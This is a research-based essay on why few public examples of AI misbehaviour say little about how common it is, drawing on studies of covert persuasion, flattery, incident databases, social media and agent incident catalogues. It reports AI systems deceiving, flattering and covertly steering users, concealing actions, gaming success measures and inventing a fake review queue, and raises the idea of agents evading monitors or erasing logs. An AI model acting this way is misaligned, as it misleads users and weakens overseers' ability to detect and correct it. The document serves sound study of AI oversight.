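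Later work has found much the same as the research on GPT-3, which is now obsolete. In a study by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, more than 2,500 participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and standardised testing. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of the suggested text. About three-quarters of the people with an AI assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, so by this measure at most about a quarter noticed the bias.

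Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that participants' attitudes shifted even when Naaman told them, before or after the task, that the AI was biased. Users who get a general warning have a reason to check the AI's output but nothing to compare it with.

In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without knowing its slant. The biased chatbots shifted their opinions and decisions whether or not the slant matched their politics.

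### Advertising inside the answer

Advertising is a useful test because researchers know which products the chatbot is promoting, so they can check whether a suspicious user is right. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue using either a search engine or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

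Afterwards, the participants said whether they had perceived any bias, and those who reported bias named the products they thought the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the named products that were sponsored, and people who reported no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
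| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, compared with 14.6% when the chatbot was instructed to conceal its persuasion. The covert chatbot was less persuasive, but its users still chose sponsored books about twice as often as expected by chance.

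The two chatbot habits most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the alternatives and describing them flatly. Salvi and colleagues didn't control these habits experimentally, so they can't be sure that the habits caused the choices. A shopper could easily miss them, though, because a dull description of a novel looks the same whether the chatbot is underselling it or the novel is dull.

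The low score in the labelled condition is harder to interpret. Some participants may have read the word "Sponsored" and not thought of it as bias. But people do overlook labels. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), which put advertisements into a chatbot's answers, 29 of the 60 people shown a disclosure label neither noticed it nor clicked on it.

### Why pleasant distortions go unreported

In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people were three times as likely to notice the assistant's slant when it contradicted their own views. A slanted answer seems sensible to users who agree with it, so they have less reason to look closely.

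On a public controversy, a slant that pleases one side will annoy the other, so some users will always have a reason to look for it. Flattery is different because the chatbot flatters each user about their own ideas. A man who hears that his business plan is excellent would like to believe it, and the people who could correct him, such as his competitors or his bank, don't see the answer.

Some people who notice distorted answers don't mind them. In Shi and colleagues' interviews, 8 of the 25 people who recognised the flattery preferred the flattering reply, but only 1 of 31 preferred the reply that promoted Amazon products. The 25 presumably include some who recognised the flattery only after the interviewer had explained it. One participant described flattery as manipulation, "just not in a bad way".

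Users who enjoy a conversation have little reason to complain about it. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), language models consistently favoured Joe Biden in conversations about the 2024 American election and moved participants towards him. Many participants, including many whose leanings had changed, said they enjoyed the conversation and wanted to continue it. Anthropic also found, in a study of its own conversation logs, that users tended to rate potentially harmful conversations favourably.

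Users respond very differently to distortions that annoy them. In *Ads that Talk Back*, most of the people who mentioned the advertising told the chatbot to stop it, and one asked it to "remove the portion about nike, please."

A developer that relies on complaints will therefore hear more about padding and advertisements than about flattery, even if flattery is more common. Users can also complain about flattery once it becomes absurd, as they did after a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

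### Many users, few of them alert

Someone defending the argument from silence can accept all of these results. Even if most people miss a distortion, a popular chatbot has so many users that a few alert ones are enough to catch it. As with the chance of silence, if each of n users has a probability p of noticing, the chance that nobody notices is (1 − p)^n.

The low percentages in these experiments don't by themselves refute the argument from silence. With the covertly persuasive chatbot, 14.6% of users reported bias. At that rate, the chance that none of 50 users would report it is about 1 in 2,700. If millions of people saw the behaviour, at least hundreds of thousands would notice it at a rate of 15%.

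The minority who notice bias can also be quite accurate. Among the people who reported bias in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, an average of 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored when the chatbot persuaded openly, and 68.0% when it tried to hide the persuasion. Repetition also makes bias easier to notice. One participant in *Ads that Talk Back* complained that the chatbot had mentioned the same brand three times. In the book experiment, each session had different sponsored titles, but a real advertiser would presumably promote the same brand to everybody, so users who compared their suspicions online would find that they were all complaining about the same company.

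A large user base also produces many false alarms. An estimated 12% of the people using the search engine, and about 10% of those whose chatbot described every book neutrally, also reported bias (these figures come from dividing the detection scores by the accuracy of those who reported bias). They were partly right, because the systems promoted books by listing them first, but the search users named the right products only 24.4% of the time, hardly better than chance. In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023), several participants reported biased suggestions although the researchers had found none, and the researchers suspected that news coverage of AI bias had prompted these reports. If 15% of users complain about a covertly biased chatbot and 10% complain about an ordinary one, a reader of the complaints will struggle to tell the two chatbots apart unless the complaints agree on details.

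Having many users doesn't help when no single user has enough information to notice a distortion. In the cover letter example, suppose the chatbot changes "led" to "helped lead" in 10% of men's letters and 12% of women's, and that an undistorted model would do it in 10% of both. A woman is then 1.2 times as likely to get this edit if the model is distorted, so if she had thought there was a 5% chance of such a distortion, getting the edit should raise her estimate to only 6%. That doesn't give her good reason to complain, and the same is true of every other woman who gets the edit, however many of them there are. The formula for many users assumes that each one has some chance of seeing enough to notice the distortion, and here that chance is practically zero.

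The evidence is spread over thousands of private conversations. Somebody would need about 3,800 letters from women and as many from men to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 10% and 12% at the usual 5% significance level. A large recruitment agency might have that many, but it would still have to think of sorting them by sex and counting the edits. A curious user could submit the same letter under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the answers, but she would learn very little from one pair because chatbots often give different answers to identical requests.

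Other distortions are also hard for a single user to notice. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites a study in which AI suggestions pushed writing towards Western norms, so that Indian authors described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. An author who accepts one bland phrase about Diwali cannot see that thousands of others are accepting it too. Some distortions affect people other than the user. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines systematic differences in how readers perceive people who write with AI, and a writer rarely learns what readers would have thought of the unassisted version.

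Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, warn that a model might answer most people neutrally and steer only those who seem vulnerable. In that case, the users best at spotting manipulation may never receive a manipulative answer, and those who do may be the least likely to recognise it.

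## What gets reported and shared

A bad answer becomes public only if someone who notices it also realises that the AI was at fault, keeps a copy and shows it to other people. In most cases, at least one of these steps probably doesn't happen.

### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes this path as six filters. The paper explains how a failure gets into an incident database, a public catalogue of AI failures compiled mostly from news reports, but most of the filters also apply to social media posts.

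Several things have to happen before the case of the tenant whose lease summary left out the rent clause appears in an incident database. The harm has to be detectable, which it won't be until her rent goes up. She has to recognise it as an AI failure, but she may well blame the landlord, or herself for not reading the lease. A record of the failure, such as her conversation with the AI, has to survive and reach someone who will report it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

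The table follows a million instances of the lease omission and a million instances of a chatbot insulting someone who asked for a recipe. The pass rates are invented, and each is a share of the instances that passed the previous filter.

| Filter | Lease omission: share passing | Left | Insult: share passing | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5% | 50,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| Attribution to AI | 50% | 25,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |
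| Recording | 40% | 10,000 | 80% | 800,000 |
| Disclosure | 1% | 100 | 5% | 40,000 |
| Capture by a database | 2% | 2 | 2% | 800 |
| Fit with its scope | 50% | 1 | 50% | 400 |

Only one omission in a million reaches the database, even though none of these rates looks absurdly low by itself. The insult is 400 times as likely to reach it, although the rates for the two failures differ by at most a factor of 20 at any single filter. Mengesha and colleagues likewise warn that biases at different stages multiply.

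They give a high chance of inclusion to failures such as a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a public statement from the company, or a fatal self-driving car collision that a regulator investigates. Cases of algorithmic bias that end up in court have a moderate chance. They give a low chance to a hypothetical credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people living in certain postcodes. The harm is real but spread thinly, nobody affected can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern.

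Incident reporting depends on a small number of people. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the best-known catalogues, had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of them. Most contributors submit an incident when they read an article about one. If they get busy, the count can fall even if AI systems haven't changed. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a dip in the database's 2022 intake to limits in data collection rather than fewer incidents.

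The other large catalogue, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses language models to sort news stories automatically. It is much bigger, partly because it only groups articles published within a four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later can count as a second incident.

Incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database (AIID) also receive uneven attention. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 AIID incidents and found between 1 and 58 reports for each. Sean McGregor noted in the database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational.

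The AIID's scope is a particular problem for distortions that are visible only in aggregate. Its editors look for discrete incidents, or sometimes clusters of them, and a chatbot that softens women's cover letters slightly more often than men's produces no event to enter. Even for ordinary entries, what counts as an incident is not always clear. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

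### What people think is worth posting

A user has to decide that a failure is worth posting, even on social media, where no editor has to approve it. Most people who say "we would have heard about it" are thinking of social media.

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from December 2022 to November 2025. Earlier research had shown that novelty and strong emotion often drive what people post, so they treated the changing mix of topics as a record of what users found "worth posting about". They couldn't measure these motives directly, because that would require knowing what people did with ChatGPT but didn't post about.

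Emotion seems to strongly affect what people report. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum filled with complaints about the new model, the removal of the older GPT-4o and lost conversations. Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 such posts, and at least 30.5% of them involved emotional support or attachment. Conversations of that kind made up only about 2% of ChatGPT use. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in how the change affected people, because those who were attached to GPT-4o had more to lose than those who used it for spreadsheets. Still, anyone who estimated ChatGPT use from that week's complaints would have overestimated the share of these conversations by a factor of about 15.

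In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues come closest to testing whether the failures people post about are the ones they encounter. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way the user hadn't wanted. They sorted these failures into 23 categories, such as ignoring an instruction or claiming to have done something it hadn't. Then they showed each of 73 experienced users written examples from five of the categories and asked whether the same thing had ever happened to them.

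The ranking of failures on Reddit was almost uncorrelated with their ranking by how many participants had experienced them (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| Failure | Share of failures described on Reddit | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Gaming the measure of success | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
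| Giving in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |

Almost every participant had encountered an agent that gave in too easily, while only one had experienced a leak of private information. Reddit users nevertheless described leaks more often than agents giving in.

The correlation is uncertain because, with 23 categories and about 16 people judging each, a moderate correlation in either direction would also fit the data. The two rankings also measure different things, since a participant who had seen flattery once counted the same as one who saw it every day. Participants could also report only the failures they had noticed. The results are strong evidence against inferring how common failures are directly from how often they appear on Reddit, but they don't show that posts carry no information about frequency.

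Memory also limits what gets reported. Before showing the examples, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time when an agent let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the relevant kind. Nobody mentioned flattery, although 81% of those later asked about it said they had experienced it. People who can't recall a failure when a researcher asks are unlikely to post about it unprompted.

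The participants also thought the more serious failures would be harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, their ratings of severity and noticeability had a correlation of −0.61. Bypassing a security control, for instance, scored high on severity and low on noticeability. These ratings were impressions, often of failures the person had never experienced, and people may find hidden things more alarming. But if the impressions are roughly right, the failures missing from social media are not necessarily trivial.

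### What keeps people quiet

Some conversations are too private to post. Someone who asked a chatbot about impotence or debt would have to reveal the question to complain about the answer. Pseudonyms help, and Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) chose Reddit for *Move Fast and Mend Things* partly because its anonymity encourages candour. They collected about 575,000 posts on harms from AI over 18 months, including posts about grief at losing an AI companion, which people might hesitate to mention under their own names. In a check of their filter, about 30% of the posts were not about AI harms, which still leaves about 400,000. The AIID then held a little over 1,600 incidents. The totals aren't directly comparable, since many of the posts express worries rather than describe events, but many complaints clearly never reach a database.

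Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025, chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with people in the United States who sought support. When they searched the AI Incident Database for that year, they found 12 matching entries, six of which described individual cases. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. It is also probably too high, because the failure rates come from conversations that OpenAI had described as "challenging". But even if it were a hundred times too high, there would still have been about 40,000 such conversations, compared with six individual cases in the database.

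Workplace confidentiality also keeps people from sharing examples. A lawyer can't post a screenshot of a contract that a chatbot misread, and a programmer whose agent damaged a company's code may need permission to mention it. This matters more as businesses give agents longer tasks, because the people most likely to see an agent misbehave often work for employers who forbid them to share the evidence.

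People may also post less about AI failures as they become familiar. A chatbot inventing a court case was news the first time, but it attracts less attention after hundreds of similar cases. Dai and colleagues found that posts about particular uses of ChatGPT, such as programming, became a smaller share of the forum over three years. They suggest that these uses had become routine, though some of the discussion may have moved to specialised forums. In Mittal and colleagues' study, participants who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale than those who merely found it plausible. People who no longer take a failure seriously have little reason to post about it.

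According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), the AIID records an event as a "variant" if its causes and harms resemble those of an incident already in the database. But someone still has to report the new event, and journalists have little reason to write the same story again.

People can stop posting about a behaviour because a developer fixed it or because they got used to it. A month without new posts about invented citations, a familiar problem, should therefore reassure people less than a month without posts about a kind of failure nobody has seen before.

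### Searching for examples instead of waiting for them

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, went looking for examples on X. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched for posts containing evidence of "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the AI's users or developers don't share. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only contrary to the user's wishes, and called all of it "scheming-related". Most of what they found is therefore much milder than the title suggests.

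Each post had to mention AI, with a term such as a model or company name, and contain either a word suggesting scheming or a reaction such as shock or fear. It also had to include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation, because the researchers wanted to see the exchange itself rather than just someone's account of it.

The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. The paper's abstract calls these "transcripts", but at this stage they were posts that might contain something relevant.

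A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each post from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post had to include a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, and scheming had to be a better explanation than an ordinary mistake. The evidence could be partial and the behaviour could be minor. 895 posts scored at least 5. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents.

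Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold to 6 would have left 182. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and when a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In another case, Grok told a user for months that suggested edits to its online encyclopedia were in a review queue, with ticket numbers and deadlines, when no such queue existed.

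The AIID contained only a small fraction of these incidents. Somebody following AI through the news could truthfully have said they had seen almost no examples of agents deceiving their users, even though hundreds were on a public website. Those examples weren't *widely shared*, so they don't contradict the absence as defined here, but anyone who had searched for them could have found some.

Searching still finds only what users noticed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear cases of unfaithful reasoning, in which the reasoning a model displays differs from what produced its answer. They suggested that it may be too subtle for users to spot, rather than concluding that it never happens outside the laboratory. That is the right way to interpret a lack of examples when users have almost no way of seeing the behavior.

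### More misbehaviour or more attention?

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. To check whether people were just discussing the subject more, they compared this with the number of posts that had passed the first screening, which rose 1.7-fold, from about 31,000 to about 53,000. Posts that mentioned AI along with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

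The comparison does rule out growing interest in scheming as the only explanation. Interest alone should have increased weak and convincing posts by about the same factor, but the convincing ones increased almost three times as much.

Errors by the scoring model don't explain the rise either, although they could have distorted the counts. The model agreed well with human reviewers on a test of 52 posts, but only about one post in 200 passes, so even rare mistakes could make up a large share of the incidents. If the model had wrongly passed one post in 500, mistakes would account for about 62 of the first month's 65 incidents, and a test on 52 posts can't rule out an error rate that low. But at a constant error rate, mistakes would have grown only 1.7-fold, so genuine incidents must have grown more than 4.9-fold.

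The comparison can't show whether models behaved worse or people simply used agents more. After allowing for the 1.7-fold rise in discussion, a 2.9-fold increase remains unexplained. If people used agents 2.9 times as much in March as in October, that would explain all of it, even if no model misbehaved more often. Something like this is quite plausible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list a run of releases during those five months, including the agent framework OpenClaw and several new coding models, and name wider use of agents as a possible cause of the rise.

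Evidence of misbehaviour may also have become easier to recognise. It is often unclear from a screenshot of a chatbot's reply what happened, whereas an agent's log may contain the exact command that deleted a user's files. If users moved from chatbots to agents, the same rate of misbehaviour would produce more posts that score 5 or higher. People could also have learned from early viral cases which screenshots to take, which would have a similar effect.

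Dividing by 1.7 may also correct too much. If agents were misbehaving more, people would have had more to talk about, so the misbehaviour would have caused part of the rise in discussion.

The researchers acknowledge that a true estimate of how prone models are to scheming would need a count of the interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't, which posts on X can't supply. Their results do show that people posted much more good evidence of agents misbehaving in March than in October. It remains unknown whether the risk per task went up, which a user would want to know when deciding whether to trust an agent with a database.

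### Incidents that never depended on a post

METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI models, keeps an online catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. METR began collecting them for a risk report covering February and March 2026 and adds new ones as it finds them.

Eighteen of the 44 incidents come from METR's own tests. Another 21 come from the reports Anthropic publishes about its new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Companies taking part in the risk assessment shared the remaining two anonymously. None came from a news story or a user's post.

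Reports from testers and developers avoid several of the filters, because these people can read the full log of what an agent did and don't have to wait for a user to notice something odd. In 25 of the incidents, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked more closely. Ordinary users would be least likely to report cases like those five.

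But the catalogue is also selective. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and listed only the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Incidents from public documents were included only if they were described in enough detail to be usable. Anthropic has 21 entries and OpenAI has three, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's agents behave worse, because a company that published nothing would have no entries of this kind. Some laws now require developers to report certain serious incidents, but companies still disclose most of what goes into such a catalogue by choice.

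METR reports that none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from their logs, and that routine monitoring could therefore have caught every incident in the catalogue. That is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or didn't report.

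### Harm without an event

Every method so far relies on a concrete example, such as a screenshot, a log or a news story. Some harms build up so slowly that they may never produce one.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or might have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's catalogue. Each incident had to be a distinct event or episode made public through credible reporting, such as a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation.

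Sexualisation was the most commonly reported specific harm to an individual child, with 316 incidents, many involving fake nude images. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualisation is the more common harm. Dependency and subtle persuasion build up in private and "rarely generate a discrete reportable event", whereas a fake nude image circulating around a school can be reported as soon as a parent or teacher finds out.

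When a slow harm is recorded, it may be recorded as something else. In one of the researchers' cases, a fourteen-year-old boy spent months in an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot and then died by suicide. The researchers classified the harm by its outcome, so they recorded it as loss of life and noted the boy's reliance on the chatbot as the failure behind it. They point out that the relationship could end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. If he had stayed dependent on the chatbot and lived, there might have been no lawsuit or news story, and so no recorded incident.

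Their list of possible harms includes desensitisation, but none of the 1,331 incidents falls under it. Children get used to cruelty gradually, so there is no single moment at which a parent would take a screenshot. The lack of reported incidents is therefore very weak evidence that chatbots aren't desensitising children.

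## From visible examples to base rates

The number of public examples of a chatbot misbehaving doesn't establish how common the fault is. Twenty examples could come from a fault that almost nobody encounters or from one that spoils 5% of answers.

### Three quantities in one number

The formula for expected examples, N × r × v, applies whether there are some public examples or none. Very different combinations of exposure, base rate and visibility can produce the same count. In this table of invented figures, four behaviours each produce 20 public examples.

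| Behaviour | Exposure | Base rate | Instances | Visibility | Public examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting someone who wants a recipe | 10 billion messages | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 20 |
| Inventing a source | 10 billion messages | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 1 in 50,000 | 20 |
| A small company's chatbot answering in the wrong language | 1 million messages | 1 in 500 | 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 20 |
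| Leaving an important clause out of a summary | 200 million summaries | 1 in 20 | 10 million | 1 in 500,000 | 20 |

The omitted clause is 500,000 times as common as the insult. Someone counting screenshots would think they were equally common, and would probably worry more about the insult because it is easier to remember.

Dividing the count by usage is an obvious improvement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, does this with an index that combines media-reported incidents, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Its lead author works for an AI insurance company. In 2025 the incident index was 3.8 times its 2023 level, while a similar index of AI usage was 19 times its 2023 level. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%, and the fall was still steep with any one source left out.

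Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable, and it may be. But dividing by exposure leaves r × v, the base rate multiplied by visibility. If people had become a fifth as likely to report a failure, the ratio would have fallen just as far without any improvement in the models. The researchers suspect that under-reporting has grown as AI has become routine. Excluding one source at a time can't rule this out, because reporting could have fallen in several sources at once.

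Visibility also depends on who publishes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. In 336 of them, a generative AI agent took the action itself, and 24% of those caused real harm rather than just demonstrating a weakness. One security research website was the main source for 75 of the 336. Without the ten most frequent sources, the share with real harm rises to 40%. A few prolific publishers can therefore change how dangerous agents look, even if the agents behave the same way.

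Companies seldom disclose their own failures in documents they can be held accountable for. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (*Whose Risks Count?*, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

### Self-driving cars and compulsory reports

To check a count of public examples, researchers need a second count that doesn't depend on publicity. California has one for self-driving cars. State law requires every company testing them on public roads to report any collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from the news.

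The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. News stories can appear late, so the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, but the highest correlation they found was 0.199, which was not statistically significant. In 54% of months the database had no self-driving incidents, although California had at least one collision every month.

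Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. They did this separately for each series. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.062, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The paper describes the comparison as covering 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period contains only 74. The 54% is 46 months out of 85, so the share for the stated period could be between 47% and 62%, depending on how many of the 46 are among the 11 extra months. The extra months may have come after February 2025, when the media series ends. If they were included in the correlation as months without incidents, they could have distorted it too.

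Even without this error, the test is stricter than it looks. A month without media incidents could never match California's phase, because California had collisions every month. The phases agreed in 13 of the other 39 months. The two series also measure different things, since the database covers incidents outside California and includes some entries that aren't collisions, such as allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. With so few months, a true correlation as high as about 0.34 would still fit the data. News coverage and collisions could be modestly related, but nobody could have used the news to work out how many collisions there were in a given month.

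News reports can miss a fall in incidents, or even suggest a rise. In October 2023, a robotaxi made by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its cars had been in six to eight collisions a month, and afterward they were in almost none. Yet the media reported slightly more self-driving incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The increase was small enough to be chance.

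California's mileage figures also let us calculate a rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count stayed flat while the rate per mile gradually fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the number of incidents is explained by more driving, not greater danger. Their conclusion is plausible, but the decline in the rate was not statistically significant, and the calculation divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

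### A dozen entries and four million conversations

Chatbots have no equivalent of California's collision reports, so researchers have to make estimates from whatever companies publish. Mengesha and colleagues did this for conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm. They calculated in three steps that these conversations included about 4 million undesired replies in 2025, compared with 12 database entries.

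1. They estimated how many people in the United States used any chatbot in a given week. They started from ChatGPT's weekly users, took the 18% or so who are American, and scaled up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. The result rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied by 0.15%, the share of weekly ChatGPT users who, according to OpenAI, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 12 million conversations in 2025.
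3. They multiplied by the share of replies that fell short in OpenAI's tests, which they put at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

Each step needs assumptions, and several are doubtful:

- The 0.15%, which OpenAI published in October 2025, was the same in every week of 2024 and 2025.
- Each of these users had one such conversation a week.
- A company's share of web traffic matches its share of users.
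- People turned to other companies' chatbots about suicide as often as they turned to ChatGPT, and those chatbots failed as often.
- Users stayed with ChatGPT's default model.
- ChatGPT failed as often in ordinary conversations about suicide as in the "challenging" ones that OpenAI used for its tests.

The failure rates from difficult conversations are the weakest part of the estimate and probably make it too high. Reconstructing the sum suggests that about four-fifths of the 4 million comes from January to July, when the calculation uses the 60% rate. If chatbots had failed in 5% of these conversations throughout the year, the total would be 600,000, and at 1% it would be 120,000. Other errors could make the estimate too low, because some people thinking about suicide never say so explicitly and some models handle long conversations worse than short ones.

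Comparing 4 million with 12 doesn't give an under-reporting rate for deaths or injuries. The estimate counts bad replies, most of which presumably led to no physical harm, whereas journalists mostly write about cases that did.

Even the 12 entries are hard to interpret. Six are individual cases, three are safety tests, and three are stories about a general problem, one of them based on OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to count the instances of harm in these entries. It estimated between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all from two of the general stories. The OECD's catalogue had 77 matches for the same year, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed the duplicates and general stories.

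The database and the estimate also lead to different conclusions about whether chatbots were getting safer.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
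| Estimated share with an undesired reply | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

According to the estimate, a vulnerable user was less likely to get a bad reply from a chatbot in 2025 than in 2024, but so many more people were asking that the number of bad replies still rose. Someone who saw only the database entries would think chatbots had become much more dangerous. The estimated improvement is based entirely on OpenAI's test results, so it holds for chatbots in general only if other companies improved as much. After allowing for uncertainty in their figures, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that use grew while the failure rate fell.

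### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

Drug regulators have had this problem for much longer. Once a medicine is on sale, they rely heavily on *spontaneous reports*, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send in when they suspect a drug has caused harm. Like screenshots of chatbot conversations, these reports exist only when somebody suspects a problem.

Regulators never hear about most drug side effects. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review by Hazell and Shakir that put under-reporting at about 94%. Reporting rates vary widely even among severe reactions, so regulators can't correct for this by multiplying every count by 17. In Canada, only 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction were reported to the national monitoring programme over six years, or one in 25. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions to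 drugs had a report, or about one in 1.4.

Spontaneous reports are best at revealing harms that are rare and distinctive. *Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting of Congenital Malformations* describes a range of severe malformations caused by thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Many babies were born with missing or severely shortened limbs, which is otherwise very rare. A doctor who saw two or three such births had a strong reason to look for a cause, and by 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had independently connected them to the drug, though it had been on sale for about four years by then. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* emphasises that doctors' reports can reveal rare and unexpected reactions that clinical trials miss.

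Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx from 1999, made heart attacks and strokes more likely. Many users were elderly people with arthritis, and heart attacks are common at that age with or without the drug. A later trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients with no history of heart disease. A doctor with 50 such patients on rofecoxib would have expected less than one extra case. If a 74-year-old patient had a heart attack, the doctor would have had little reason to suspect the painkiller.

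More than 80 million people took rofecoxib before its manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* that the trial result could mean 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. That estimate is probably too high, because many people took the drug only briefly.

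Moslemzadeh and colleagues then tested whether ordinary medical records could have revealed the danger sooner. For British patients who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, they compared rofecoxib use in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier three-month periods. This controls for lasting differences between people, such as sex or a family history of heart disease. Patients had used the drug in 42% of the periods just before the event and 29% of the earlier ones. This method would have shown a statistically significant link within two years of the drug's launch.

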